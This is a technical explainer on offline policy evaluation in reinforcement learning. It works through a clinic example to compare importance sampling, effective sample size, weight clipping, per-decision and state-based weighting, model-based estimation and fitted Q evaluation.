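# Offline policy evaluation with limited data: variance, evaluation budgets, attacks and defences

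## Estimating how a policy will perform before running it

Offline policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how well a decision-making policy would perform, using records of decisions that a different policy made. Most of the literature calls it "off-policy evaluation". It is part of reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose a sequence of actions that collects as much reward as possible, and it matters most where trying out a policy is expensive, risky or unethical. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) gives healthcare, recommendation systems, education, dialogue systems and robotics as examples. Statisticians have also worked on this problem, in the form of evaluating "dynamic treatment regimes", which are rules that adjust a patient's treatment as the patient responds. According to the review, researchers in each community are often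 unaware of the other's work.

Offline policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how a different policy would perform. The difference between the policies causes little trouble if they mostly agree and there are plenty of records. Estimation is harder when records are few and the new policy favours situations and actions that rarely appear in them, which is the case that *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yu, Li and Zhou, 2026) aims to handle.

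### A clinic with 1,000 records

Suppose a clinic treats a chronic illness with a drug that helps in some weeks and does harm in others. Each week, for ten weeks, the clinic either gives the drug or withholds it. The state is everything the clinic knows before deciding (this week's symptom score, the treatment so far), and the action is giving or withholding the drug. The reward is a number that scores the result of one step, here 0.1 for a symptom-free week and 0 for any other week. An episode is one patient's ten weeks, and the horizon is the number of decisions in it, here ten. The return is the total reward of the episode, which in this example equals the share of weeks that were symptom-free and so lies between 0 and 1.

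A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. A clinic has records of 1,000 patients, and it chose each patient's treatment every week by flipping a fair coin. The coin flip is the behaviour policy, which is the policy that generated the logged data. A doctor proposes a different policy, which gives the drug with probability 0.9 when the symptom score is high and 0.1 when it is low. The clinic wants to know how well this target policy would perform, but has never used it to treat anyone.

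*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a real example similar to the clinic, a mobile-health trial called HeartSteps. It enrolled 44 sedentary adults, of whom only 37 remained after exclusions. Five times a day for 42 days, the trial sent each available participant, with probability 0.6, a suggestion to be active. The reward was the logarithm of the steps taken in the next half hour. As in the clinic, there were two actions with known probabilities, but the trial made up to 210 decisions per person.

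### The estimand

The quantity that OPE tries to recover, its estimand, is the policy's value, meaning its expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_{t}\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, counting from 0. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The clinic can set $\gamma = 1$, since a good tenth week is worth as much as a good first one. Tasks with no fixed end usually use a $\gamma$ below 1 to keep the sum finite.

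The subscript $\pi$ means that the expectation averages over episodes the policy $\pi$ would produce, but the coin produced the episodes in the log. The mean of the 1,000 logged returns therefore estimates the coin's value directly. To estimate the value of the doctor's rule, an analyst has to do more, such as weight each logged episode by the probability that the rule would take its actions divided by the probability that the coin would (the importance weight), or fit a model that predicts future reward.

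The clinic could also use online evaluation, which means treating new patients under the doctor's rule and averaging their returns. This removes the mismatch between the two policies but exposes patients to an untested rule.

Evaluation estimates $J$ for a fixed policy, while learning searches for a policy whose $J$ is high. Offline learning does this search using only a fixed log. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that "off-policy" learning is a looser term and often involves collecting new data along the way. Many learning algorithms estimate values as they go, but reusing those estimates as an evaluation is risky. A learned policy may pick actions that the log barely contains, where the value estimates are extrapolations. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how errors in these estimates can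 spread through the rest of the learning. The search also favours policies with high estimates, and some estimates are high only because they are wrong.

### What has to be true of the log

Every estimator of $J(\pi)$ from logged data needs assumptions about how the data was generated. Uehara and colleagues and Rawat list these assumptions in different words and at different levels of detail, but four requirements cover most of them.

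Each recorded reward must be the one that followed from the recorded actions, and each action label must refer to only one action. If "gave the drug" covers two different doses, the log mixes two treatments and the estimate describes neither. One patient's treatment also must not affect another patient's result. The estimate depends on how the reward is defined, so if symptom-free weeks are a poor measure of health, even a perfect estimate of $J$ is a poor guide to the policy's effect on health.

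The policies must overlap, meaning that any action the target policy might take, in any state it might reach, must also have some chance under the behaviour policy. The coin ensures this because both actions always have probability one half. If the clinic had never withheld the drug from very sick patients, the log would not show what happens to them without it. Rawat adds that any nonzero probability is enough in principle, but stable estimation needs probabilities well above zero.

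Offline evaluation requires that no hidden factor influence both the actions and the outcomes. A randomised log satisfies this by design, because random assignment doesn't depend on anything about the patient. Ordinary medical records don't guarantee this. Rawat gives the example of a programme that assigns more home visits to families that are doing badly. Families with many visits then have worse outcomes, so a naive comparison makes the visits look harmful. In a simulation of such a programme, visits helped the families most in need, yet a regression of outcomes on the number of visits gave a coefficient of about −0.29 and led to a policy of no visits in every large sample. That policy earned 81% of the best achievable value, while always visiting would have earned 94%. The families' needs were recorded in this simulation, but the regression left them out. If they hadn't been recorded,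 the analyst couldn't have adjusted for them.

Finally, the environment must be stable. Next year's patients must respond as the logged ones did, or the estimate won't apply to them. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, name changing environments as one reason offline estimates are often not reliable enough to decide whether to deploy a policy. Many methods make the stronger assumption that the same action in the same state has the same effect in week nine as in week one. Uehara and colleagues show that this assumption allows consistent estimation even from a single, sufficiently long record.

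Overlap is the requirement an analyst can check most directly in the log. Checking the others depends largely on knowing how the data were generated, and if one of them fails, adding data from more patients won't fix the estimate.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

An estimate $\hat{J}$ comes from a particular log, and a different 1,000 patients would have produced a different number. Bias is the difference between the average of $\hat{J}$ over all such logs and the true $J$. Variance is the average squared distance of $\hat{J}$ from its own average. Mean squared error, the usual overall score for an estimator, combines them:

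$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat{J}-J)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\hat{J}]-J)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{J})$$

The mean squared error of $\hat{J}$ is its bias squared plus its variance. The error $\hat{J}-J$ is the sum of $\hat{J}-\mathbb{E}[\hat{J}]$, which averages to zero, and $\mathbb{E}[\hat{J}]-J$, which is constant, so the cross term in the squared error averages to zero.

Which estimator is best depends on how much data there is, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that with 1,000 episodes, an unbiased estimator has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.10. Its mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is 0.0100. Another estimator is 0.05 too high on average but has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so its mean squared error is 0.0025 + 0.0009 = 0.0034. The biased estimator is the better choice here. But variance usually falls in inverse proportion to the number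 of episodes, while a bias like this one stays the same. At around 3,600 episodes the two estimators have equal error, and beyond that the unbiased one has less.

### Where the spread comes from

People say that an evaluation is "noisy" and may mean any of several things, which call for different remedies.

Episode returns vary even under the same rule. One patient may have two good weeks and the next patient nine. For returns between 0 and 1, the standard deviation $\sigma$ can't exceed 0.5, and 0.3 is a reasonable figure for the clinic. This spread comes from the patients and the policy, so collecting more data improves the estimate of $\sigma$ but doesn't reduce $\sigma$ itself.

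The log is finite. This is the variance of $\hat{J}$ from the last few paragraphs, and it does shrink as the log grows.

If a learning algorithm produced the policy, its training was random too. These algorithms start from random settings and process the data in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. In *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets*, Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a simulated walking robot and found that changing the seed could significantly alter the result, even with the same algorithm and settings. A handful of training runs can also miss the worst outcomes. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) studied a standard deep-learning algorithm on a small navigation task where about 5% of runs ended very badly. At that rate, ten runs have about a 60% chance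 of including no failures, in which case both the average and the apparent reliability are too high.

A clinic deploying one particular trained policy can ignore the randomness of training, since that policy is now fixed, but a clinic that plans to retrain every year and wants to know whether the training method works has to account for it. Suppose the true values of retrained policies have a standard deviation of 0.08, and individual patient outcomes under any one policy have a standard deviation of 0.3. Training one policy and testing it on 100 patients then gives a result with standard deviation $\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.3^2/100} \approx 0.085$. Testing that same policy on 10,000 patients only reduces this to 0.080.

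Running the target policy doesn't eliminate noise either. The mean return of $n$ new patients has standard error $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 0.3$, that is 0.095 for ten patients, 0.03 for a hundred and just under 0.01 for a thousand. For ten patients, the usual 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.26 because $\sigma$ is estimated from only ten returns. If the measured mean is 0.60, the interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.81.

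Comparing policies is harder still. If two policies have true values of 0.60 and 0.65 and each is tested on ten patients, the worse policy comes out ahead roughly 35% of the time. Each policy needs nearly 300 patients for the true difference to equal two standard errors. These figures are for the favourable case, in which every episode comes from the policy being tested. An offline estimate uses episodes from another policy and usually has a larger variance.

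### Which decision each estimate serves

In practice, evaluation is one step in a longer process. Practitioners collect data, train a set of candidate policies on it, estimate their values offline and select among them. They may then test a few online before letting the chosen policy continue learning through interaction, which is called offline-to-online training.

The log alone is enough to estimate the value of current practice, which a new policy has to beat. In the clinic, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.01.

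Training yields many candidate policies because the outcome depends heavily on the algorithm and its hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues used four algorithms with four settings each, which gave sixteen policies per dataset. Offline estimates can be used to rank these candidates for closer study, or to decide whether a policy is good enough to try on anyone. An estimator that overstates every candidate's value by 0.1 ranks them perfectly but is dangerous for the second use, because it can approve a policy that isn't good enough. In the robot experiments, offline estimates could be far from the true values but often correlated with them, so the researchers used the estimates only to decide which policies to try first.

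For either decision, the episodes used to evaluate a policy should not be the ones used to train or select it. Rawat lists evaluation on held-back observations among the valid ways to get an interval for a learned rule. But splitting the clinic's log in half would leave 500 episodes for training and selection and 500 for evaluation, which would raise the standard error of the evaluation by about 40%.

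Teams use online tests to choose which policy to commit to. In *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) measure the budget for these tests in episodes and assume that each test gives one noisy return, not the policy's true value. They also consider when deployment begins, meaning when performance starts to count. A team may train one policy and deploy it unchanged, choose among several policies before or after deployment, or keep training one policy on the new data. With a simulated robot, the starting point of deployment is mostly a matter of accounting, but in a clinic, tests involve patients even before deployment. Jackson and colleagues found that many papers on offline learning had in effect used online tests to choose among policies before reporting a score. The test budgets differed between papers and were rarely made explicit, so the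 published scores are often not comparable.

Further training sometimes makes a policy worse, so once online training starts, practitioners use performance estimates to decide whether to continue with a policy, stop, or switch to another. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai stress that evaluation and training draw on the same limited supply of interaction, so a step used to measure a policy can't also be used to improve it.

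## Importance weighting and how its variance grows with the number of decisions

The coin and the doctor's rule can both produce any sequence of treatments, but with different probabilities. Importance sampling corrects for this difference by weighting each episode. An episode that the doctor's rule is three times as likely to produce as the coin gets a weight of 3, and one that it is a tenth as likely to produce gets a weight of 0.1.

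### Why the estimate is unbiased

Let $\tau$ be an episode with $H$ decisions, $\pi$ the target policy and $b$ the behaviour policy. The probability of $\tau$ under the target policy is

$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The factors written $p$ describe the patients: how ill they are at the start and how they respond to treatment. These factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and what remains is the importance weight of the episode:

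$$w(\tau)=\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)}=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each logged return $G_i$ by its weight $w_i$ and takes the mean, $\hat J_{\mathrm{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_i w_iG_i$. Its expectation over logs is

$$\mathbb{E}_b[wG]=\sum_\tau P_b(\tau)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)}\,G(\tau)=\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)=J(\pi)$$

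The middle step requires overlap, because the sum would omit any episode that the coin could never produce. The derivation doesn't require a model of the illness. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) notes that the method also doesn't assume the process is Markov, so a patient's response may depend on the whole history, not only the current state. Setting every return to 1 in the same derivation shows that the weights average 1.

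### Ten decisions, then twenty

Since the logged episodes are independent, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat J_{\mathrm{IS}})=\frac{\mathbb{E}_b[w^2G^2]-J(\pi)^2}{n}$$

With returns between 0 and 1, the variance depends mostly on $\mathbb{E}_b[w^2]$, the second moment of the weights. A decision where the coin matched the doctor's preferred choice has a ratio of $0.9/0.5=1.8$, and any other decision has a ratio of $0.1/0.5=0.2$. The mean square of the ratio is $0.5\times1.8^2+0.5\times0.2^2=1.64$.

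If the ratios at different steps are independent, the expected square of their product is the product of their expected squares:

$$\mathbb{E}_b[w^2]=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_b[w_t^2]=1.64^H$$

In the clinic, later states depend on earlier treatments, but the formula still holds exactly because the mean square is 1.64 in every state. Liu and colleagues show that when the mean square differs between states, its largest value raised to the power $H$ is an upper limit.

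For ten decisions the second moment is about 141, and for twenty it is about 19,800. Suppose that returns under either policy have mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.3 and are unrelated to the weights. The estimate from 1,000 ten-week records then has a standard deviation of about 0.25, compared with 0.095 for an estimate from treating ten new patients under the doctor's rule. With twenty decisions the standard deviation rises to about 3.0, whereas guessing 0.5 without using the log would give an error of at most 0.5.

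The table shows where the trouble comes from, by the number of weeks in which the coin matched the doctor's preferred choice.

| Matching weeks out of 10 | Weight | Expected patients among 1,000 | Share of episodes under the doctor's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 357 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 9 | 39.7 | 9.8 | 39% |
| 8 | 4.4 | 44 | 19% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 117 | 6% |
| 6 or fewer | below 0.06 | 828 | 1% |

On average, a log of this size contains about one patient with ten matches, but such patients would make up 35% of all patients under the doctor's rule. The 828 patients in the last row contribute almost nothing to the estimate. Patients with ten matches also account for 88% of the second moment of the weights, and about 38% of logs of this size contain no such patient.

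Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the weight of a single episode converges to zero as the horizon grows, even though its expectation stays at 1. In the clinic, each decision multiplies a typical weight by 0.6, the geometric mean of 1.8 and 0.2. The average stays at 1 because of large weights that become rarer and larger as the horizon grows. Liu and colleagues also prove that the variance of ordinary importance sampling eventually grows at least exponentially with the horizon, at a rate that rises with the difference between the policies. Researchers call this the curse of horizon.

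Importance sampling itself causes some of this variance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) considers a log from a uniformly random policy and a target policy that always picks one fixed action in each state. A moderately large log intuitively contains enough information to evaluate any policy, yet the variance is still exponential in the number of decisions. In the clinic, a rule with no randomness would have a second moment of $2^{10}=1{,}024$, and only about one patient in 1,000 would have a weight above zero. The other 999 followed the rule in some weeks and not in others, and ordinary importance sampling discards everything they show about how patients respond. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) adds that exponential growth is generally unavoidable when there are very many states, unless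 the analyst makes further assumptions.

### Effective sample size, and why it can look healthy

The effective sample size converts a weighted log into an equivalent number of episodes from the target policy. One version is a property of the two policies and the size of the log:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_b[w^2]}$$

With ten weekly decisions per patient, the clinic's 1,000 records are equivalent to about 7 new patients, and it would need about 14,000 records to match 100. With twenty decisions, the 1,000 records are equivalent to about 0.05 new patients, and matching 100 would take about two million.

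In most applications nobody knows $\mathbb{E}_b[w^2]$ exactly, so analysts compute a sample version from the weights in the log:

$$\widehat{n}_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the approximations that lead from the variance of an estimate to each of these formulas. The sample version lies between 1 and $n$, so it cannot equal 0.05, and it cannot detect when an estimator has infinite variance.

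The sample version of the effective sample size can also be highest when the log is least representative of the doctor's rule. If a clinic log has no ten-match patient and the expected number of every other kind, the sample version is 26. Adding one ten-match patient makes the log far more representative, but the sample version falls to 7. With twenty decisions, four logs in five contain no patient with 18 or more matches, although such patients would make up 68% of episodes under the doctor's rule. In a typical log without them, the sample version is about 3, some 60 times the true effective sample size.

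Rawat gives a more extreme example, in which the exact variance of the weights is 73,000 at 32 decisions and 5.8 billion at 64. The variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was nevertheless lower at 64 decisions than at 32, because the episodes that make the variance so large were too rare to appear in the sample.

Collecting more data doesn't make this kind of check trustworthy. A common practice is to collect samples until the variance estimated from those same samples is small. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, for any tolerance, this check will probably pass at or before a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however different the two distributions are. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) lists a more conservative measure, which is 1 divided by the largest weight's share of the total. In the clinic example,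 this gives 16 without a ten-match patient and about 3 with one. Both values are lower, but this measure also improves when the crucial patient is absent.

The mean weight should be 1, so computing it is an easy extra check. It is about 0.65 in the ten-decision log with no ten-match patient, and about 0.3 in the typical twenty-decision log. The check is noisy, because two ten-match patients in the ten-decision log would raise the mean to nearly 1.4.

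Effective sample size also ignores the returns. Elvira and colleagues give an example where the two distributions are identical, so every weight is 1 and the measure equals $n$, yet the relative error in estimating the probability of a rare event grows without limit as the event gets rarer. A clinic could have a perfect effective sample size and still know very little about a side effect that affects one patient in 5,000. In some of their other examples, the measure was lower than the true figure, so a low value is a good reason to suspect an estimate but doesn't prove that it is bad.

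Chatterjee and Diaconis also showed that importance sampling needs roughly $e^{D}$ samples, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target distribution from the behaviour distribution, that is, the average of $\log w$ under the target policy. For the clinic this gives about 40 records at ten decisions and 1,570 at twenty. These thresholds are much lower than the second moments because the logarithm reduces the influence of the largest weights, but they still grow exponentially, by a factor of 1.44 per decision. Reaching the threshold does not guarantee a small error. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) sets out the full theorem for estimating a probability, in which bringing just the first term of the error bound down to 10% takes 10,000 times as many records as the threshold.

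### Normalising or capping the weights

Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes:

$$\hat J_{\mathrm{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The result is a weighted average of logged returns, so it can't fall outside their range. This estimator also removes the error that arises when a log's total weight is too high or too low. Under the assumptions above, the standard deviation for the ten-decision clinic falls from 0.25 to about 0.1. The quantity $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ approximates the variance of this estimator, not the ordinary one.

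Normalising the weights introduces bias. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is just that patient's return under the behaviour policy, whatever the target policy is. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the expected estimate of an estimator with the same normalisation moves from the behaviour policy's value towards the target policy's as the log grows. The bias disappears in the limit, but in a small log it tends to make a new policy look too much like the old one, so improvements and deteriorations both look smaller than they are.

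Clipping, also called truncation, replaces $w_i$ with $\min(w_i,M)$ for some cap $M$. The second moment of the clipped weights can't exceed $M$, however long the episodes are. When rewards are never negative, the bias is always downwards:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J_{\mathrm{clip}}]-J(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_b\big[\max(w-M,0)\,G\big]$$

A cap of 50 in the ten-decision clinic affects only the ten-match patients. It cuts the second moment from 141 to 19 and the standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.09. It also removes 30% of the total weight, so a policy worth 0.60 gets an average estimate of 0.42. The root mean squared error is about 0.20, a modest improvement on 0.25, and beyond roughly 1,700 records the unclipped estimator has the smaller error. Weighted importance sampling does better than either here. (A cap also limits how far one forged record can move the estimate.)

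Both the ordinary and the weighted estimator are prone to rare large errors. *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* (Metelli, Russo and Restelli, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, an error limit that holds with probability $1-\delta$ must grow like $\sqrt{1/\delta}$ for both estimators. For well-behaved averages, it grows like $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$. Moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence therefore makes the limit about seven times as wide for these estimators in the worst case, compared with about one and a half times as wide for well-behaved averages.

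They propose a smooth alternative to clipping. In its simplest form it replaces $w$ with

$$\frac{w}{1-\lambda+\lambda w}$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Small weights barely change, and no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.02$, the clinic's weight of 4.4 becomes 4.1 and its weight of 357 becomes 44. A larger $\lambda$ means more bias and lighter tails. If the second moment is finite and the analyst picks $\lambda$ to suit it, the error limit grows only like $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$, which matches the best rate that any estimator can achieve up to a constant. The constant matters in small logs, though. For the clinic's 1,000 records at 95% confidence, their guarantee allows an error of 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

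### Weighting each reward separately

A treatment in week nine can't affect symptoms in week two, so the week-two reward doesn't need the week-nine ratio. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point:

$$\hat J_{\mathrm{PDIS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, w^{(i)}_{0:t}\,r^{(i)}_t,\qquad w_{0:t}=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{b(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

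The estimator stays unbiased because the ratios it leaves out average 1, given everything that happened before them.

If every week in the clinic is equally likely to be symptom-free and every pair of weeks is equally correlated, this reduces the standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.08 with ten decisions and from 3.0 to 0.5 with twenty, though 0.5 is still too large to be useful. The last rewards are still multiplied by nearly the full product of ratios, so the variance still grows exponentially. Liu and colleagues prove that exponential growth is usual when $\gamma$ is near 1 and rewards don't fade with time. One of their conditions for polynomial growth is that $\gamma$ times the largest one-step ratio is at most 1. The clinic would need a $\gamma$ of 0.56 or less, and at 0.56 the fourth week counts about a sixth as much as the first.

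Liu and colleagues show that dropping irrelevant ratios can increase variance, using a problem with two decisions. At each decision, the behaviour policy picks each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the target policy picks action 1 with probability 0.6. The first reward is 1 whatever the action. The second is 0 after action 1 and 1 after action 2.

| Actions | Return | Weight | Ordinary estimate | Per-decision estimate |
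|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.92 | 2.16 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.44 |

Each row has probability 0.25, and both estimators average 1.4, the correct value. But the variance is 0.12 for the ordinary estimator and 0.2448 for the per-decision one. The target policy prefers the action with the lower reward, so high weights go with low returns and the two partly cancel. Per-decision weighting doesn't multiply the first reward by the second ratio, so it loses some of that cancellation.

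Their sufficient condition for per-decision weighting to be at least as good is that, for every reward and every later point in the episode, the cumulative weight up to that point correlates positively with the product of that weight and the reward. Roughly, this means that the target policy favours episodes with higher rewards. They expect this to hold in many applications where the target policy is close to optimal.

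Per-decision weighting can be less accurate than ordinary importance sampling even when the target policy is good. Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, evaluated near-optimal policies on a simple task where an agent moves along a line, is penalised 1 per step and receives a final reward. In the largest version of the task, per-decision weighting had a mean squared error of 15.2, against 0.30 for ordinary importance sampling. The step penalties and the final reward nearly cancel in a good episode, and giving them different weights probably disrupts this cancellation.

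### Leaving out decisions that hardly matter

Bossens and Thomas remove ratios by state instead of by time. If the choice of action in some states has little effect on what follows, the difference between the policies in those states is irrelevant to the return, and its ratios only add noise. Their estimator multiplies ratios only over the set $S_B$ of states that matter:

$$\hat J_{\mathrm{state}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n G_i\prod_{t:\,s_t^{(i)}\in S_B}\frac{\pi(a_t^{(i)}\mid s_t^{(i)})}{b(a_t^{(i)}\mid s_t^{(i)})}$$

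Let $A$ be the product of the ratios the estimator leaves out and $B$ the product of those it keeps. Because $A$ averages 1, the size of the bias is the covariance between $A$ and $BG$. The bias is zero if the omitted decisions are unrelated to the rest of the weighted return. The variance bound grows exponentially with the largest number of visits to states in $S_B$, rather than with the length of the episode. If the clinic's drug made a difference in only four of the ten weeks, the second moment would be $1.64^4\approx7.2$, and the 1,000 records would have an effective sample size of about 140 patients instead of 7.

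Bossens and Thomas give two ways to find the states to drop. One searches over sets of states and estimates the covariance and variance for each set from the log. The other fits a model of the environment and drops a state if the predicted future reward is nearly the same for every action. The second needs less computation, and they used it for their main comparisons. Either method can pick the wrong states when the log is small, and dropping a state that matters introduces a bias that more data won't remove.

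The gains varied widely between tasks. On the line task, most states force the agent's next move whatever action it picks. Dropping those states cut the mean squared error of ordinary importance sampling from 0.30 to 0.003 in the largest version. In an inventory task with 100 episodes, the normalised error of weighted importance sampling fell from 0.049 to 0.009. In a taxi simulation with 2,000 states and an effective horizon of 1,000, it fell by only 3%, and at a horizon of 250 it rose by 7%. The results include several such exceptions, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. The method depends on the task having many unimportant decisions, and in the taxi task nearly every move affects the route. Methods that weight by how often each policy visits a state, instead of multiplying ratios, did far better on the taxi task.

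### Estimating the behaviour policy's probabilities

The clinic knows that its coin was fair, but analysts of ordinary medical records have to estimate the behaviour policy, so the denominator of every ratio is an estimate. Suppose the true probability of the doctor's preferred choice was 0.5 but the analyst uses 0.45, an error of one standard error if the estimate comes from 100 decisions. Each matching decision then has a ratio of 2.0 instead of 1.8, which is 11% too high. The weight is 2.9 times its correct value after ten matches and 8 times after twenty. If the same error applied in every state, the average weight over ten decisions would be 2.4, and ordinary importance sampling would value a policy worth 0.60 at about 1.4. Normalising the weights would correct their total but not the extra influence of the episodes with the most matches.

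Estimated probabilities can also work better than the true ones, because they correct for chance imbalances in who received which treatment. Consider a clinic that makes one decision per patient and gives the drug with probability 0.5, where 530 of 1,000 patients happened to receive it. If the target policy gives the drug with probability 0.9, the weights of the drug patients should sum to 900. They sum to 954 with the true probability of 0.5, and to exactly 900 with the observed frequency of 0.53.

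*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) shows how these effects combine over many decisions. For ordinary and per-decision importance sampling, estimating the behaviour policy lowers the variance in large samples. Letting the estimate depend on more of the patient's history lowers it further, even when the true policy ignores history. But estimation also adds bias, and the paper's upper bound on that bias contains the factor $C^{2T}/n^{3/2}$, where $C$ is a limit on the one-step ratio and $T$ is the horizon. The bias shrinks faster than the standard error as records accumulate, but it can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. In simulations of balancing a pole on a cart, history-dependent estimates generally reduced the error of per-decision weighting in large samples, but they gave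 more bias than weighting with the known probabilities.

So known probabilities are worth keeping when records are few and episodes are long, as in the HeartSteps trial. Using them avoids this bias but does not reduce the variance.

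## Estimators that accept bias to reduce variance

With few records, a biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. On a scale from 0 to 100, an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 30 has a root mean squared error of 30, while one that is 10 too high on average but has a standard deviation of 5 has an error of about 11.2. With 100 times as much data, the errors are 3 and about 10, so the unbiased estimate is more accurate.

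When records are few and episodes are long, a biased estimate may well be more accurate than an unbiased one. There are four main ways to get one: fit a model of the environment, fit a function that predicts future reward, weight states instead of whole episodes, or combine predictions with weights.

These estimators are easier to compare in a simplified clinic. Suppose a week is symptom-free with probability 0.8 if the patient gets the treatment the doctor's rule prefers, and 0.4 otherwise. The symptom score is low after a symptom-free week and high after any other. The coin picks the preferred treatment half the time, so its value is 0.60. The doctor's rule picks it 90% of the time, so its true value is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.4=0.76$.

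### Learning a model of the environment

The analyst counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, averages the rewards, and works out what the target policy would earn if these estimates were exactly right. With $\hat P$ for the estimated transition probabilities and $\hat R$ for the estimated mean rewards, the calculation runs backwards from the last decision, starting with $\hat V_H=0$:

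$$\hat V_t(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

The estimate of $J(\pi)$ is the average of $\hat V_0$ over the starting states in the log.

This calculation uses no importance weights, so every patient-week contributes, whether or not the patient's other weeks followed the doctor's rule. The log has 10,000 patient-weeks, about half of them with the preferred treatment, so the analyst can estimate the 0.8 and the 0.4 closely. The resulting estimate of 0.76 has a standard deviation of about 0.005, compared with about 0.09 for per-decision importance sampling on the same log.

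The low variance of model-based estimators is useful only if the model is close to the truth. Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that such estimators have low variance and negligible bias when the log contains every combination of state and action often enough. In most real problems many combinations never appear, so the analyst has to assume a functional form to generalise from those that do. If the form is wrong, the estimate is biased, and the analyst generally can't tell from the log by how much.

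Suppose a drug gives a symptom-free week with probability 0.8 to patients who didn't take it the week before, and with probability 0.4 to those who did. The target policy gives the drug every week, so only the first of the ten weeks has the higher probability, and the policy's value is $(0.8+9\times0.4)/10=0.44$. Under the coin, about half of all doses follow a week without the drug. A model that predicts each week's result from that week's treatment alone will therefore estimate both the drug's success rate and the policy's value at 0.62, however many patients the data include.

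Thomas and Brunskill built two small tasks, one to show each outcome. In ModelFail, the model converges to the wrong environment and its error stops falling as data accumulate. In ModelWin, the model quickly becomes accurate and beats every estimator that uses importance weights.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) predicts future reward directly, without a model of how states change. The function it fits, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy afterwards. The true $Q$ satisfies the Bellman equation: the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. FQE turns this equation into a series of regressions. In round $k$ the analyst computes a target for each logged transition,

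$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s'_i)\,\hat Q_k(s'_i,a'),$$

and then fits $\hat Q_{k+1}$ to predict $y_i$ from $(s_i,a_i)$ by least squares. Starting from $\hat Q_0=0$, the clinic's first round predicts one week of reward, the next predicts two, and the tenth predicts all ten. The analyst then averages the final predictions over the starting states, choosing actions as the target policy would.

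FQE doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities, which helps when nobody recorded them. Its variance comes from the noise in each regression and is largest for states and actions that the target policy favours but the log rarely contains. Its bias comes from the limited set of functions the regression can fit. For example, a regression on this week's treatment alone would also give 0.62 for the drug that wears off.

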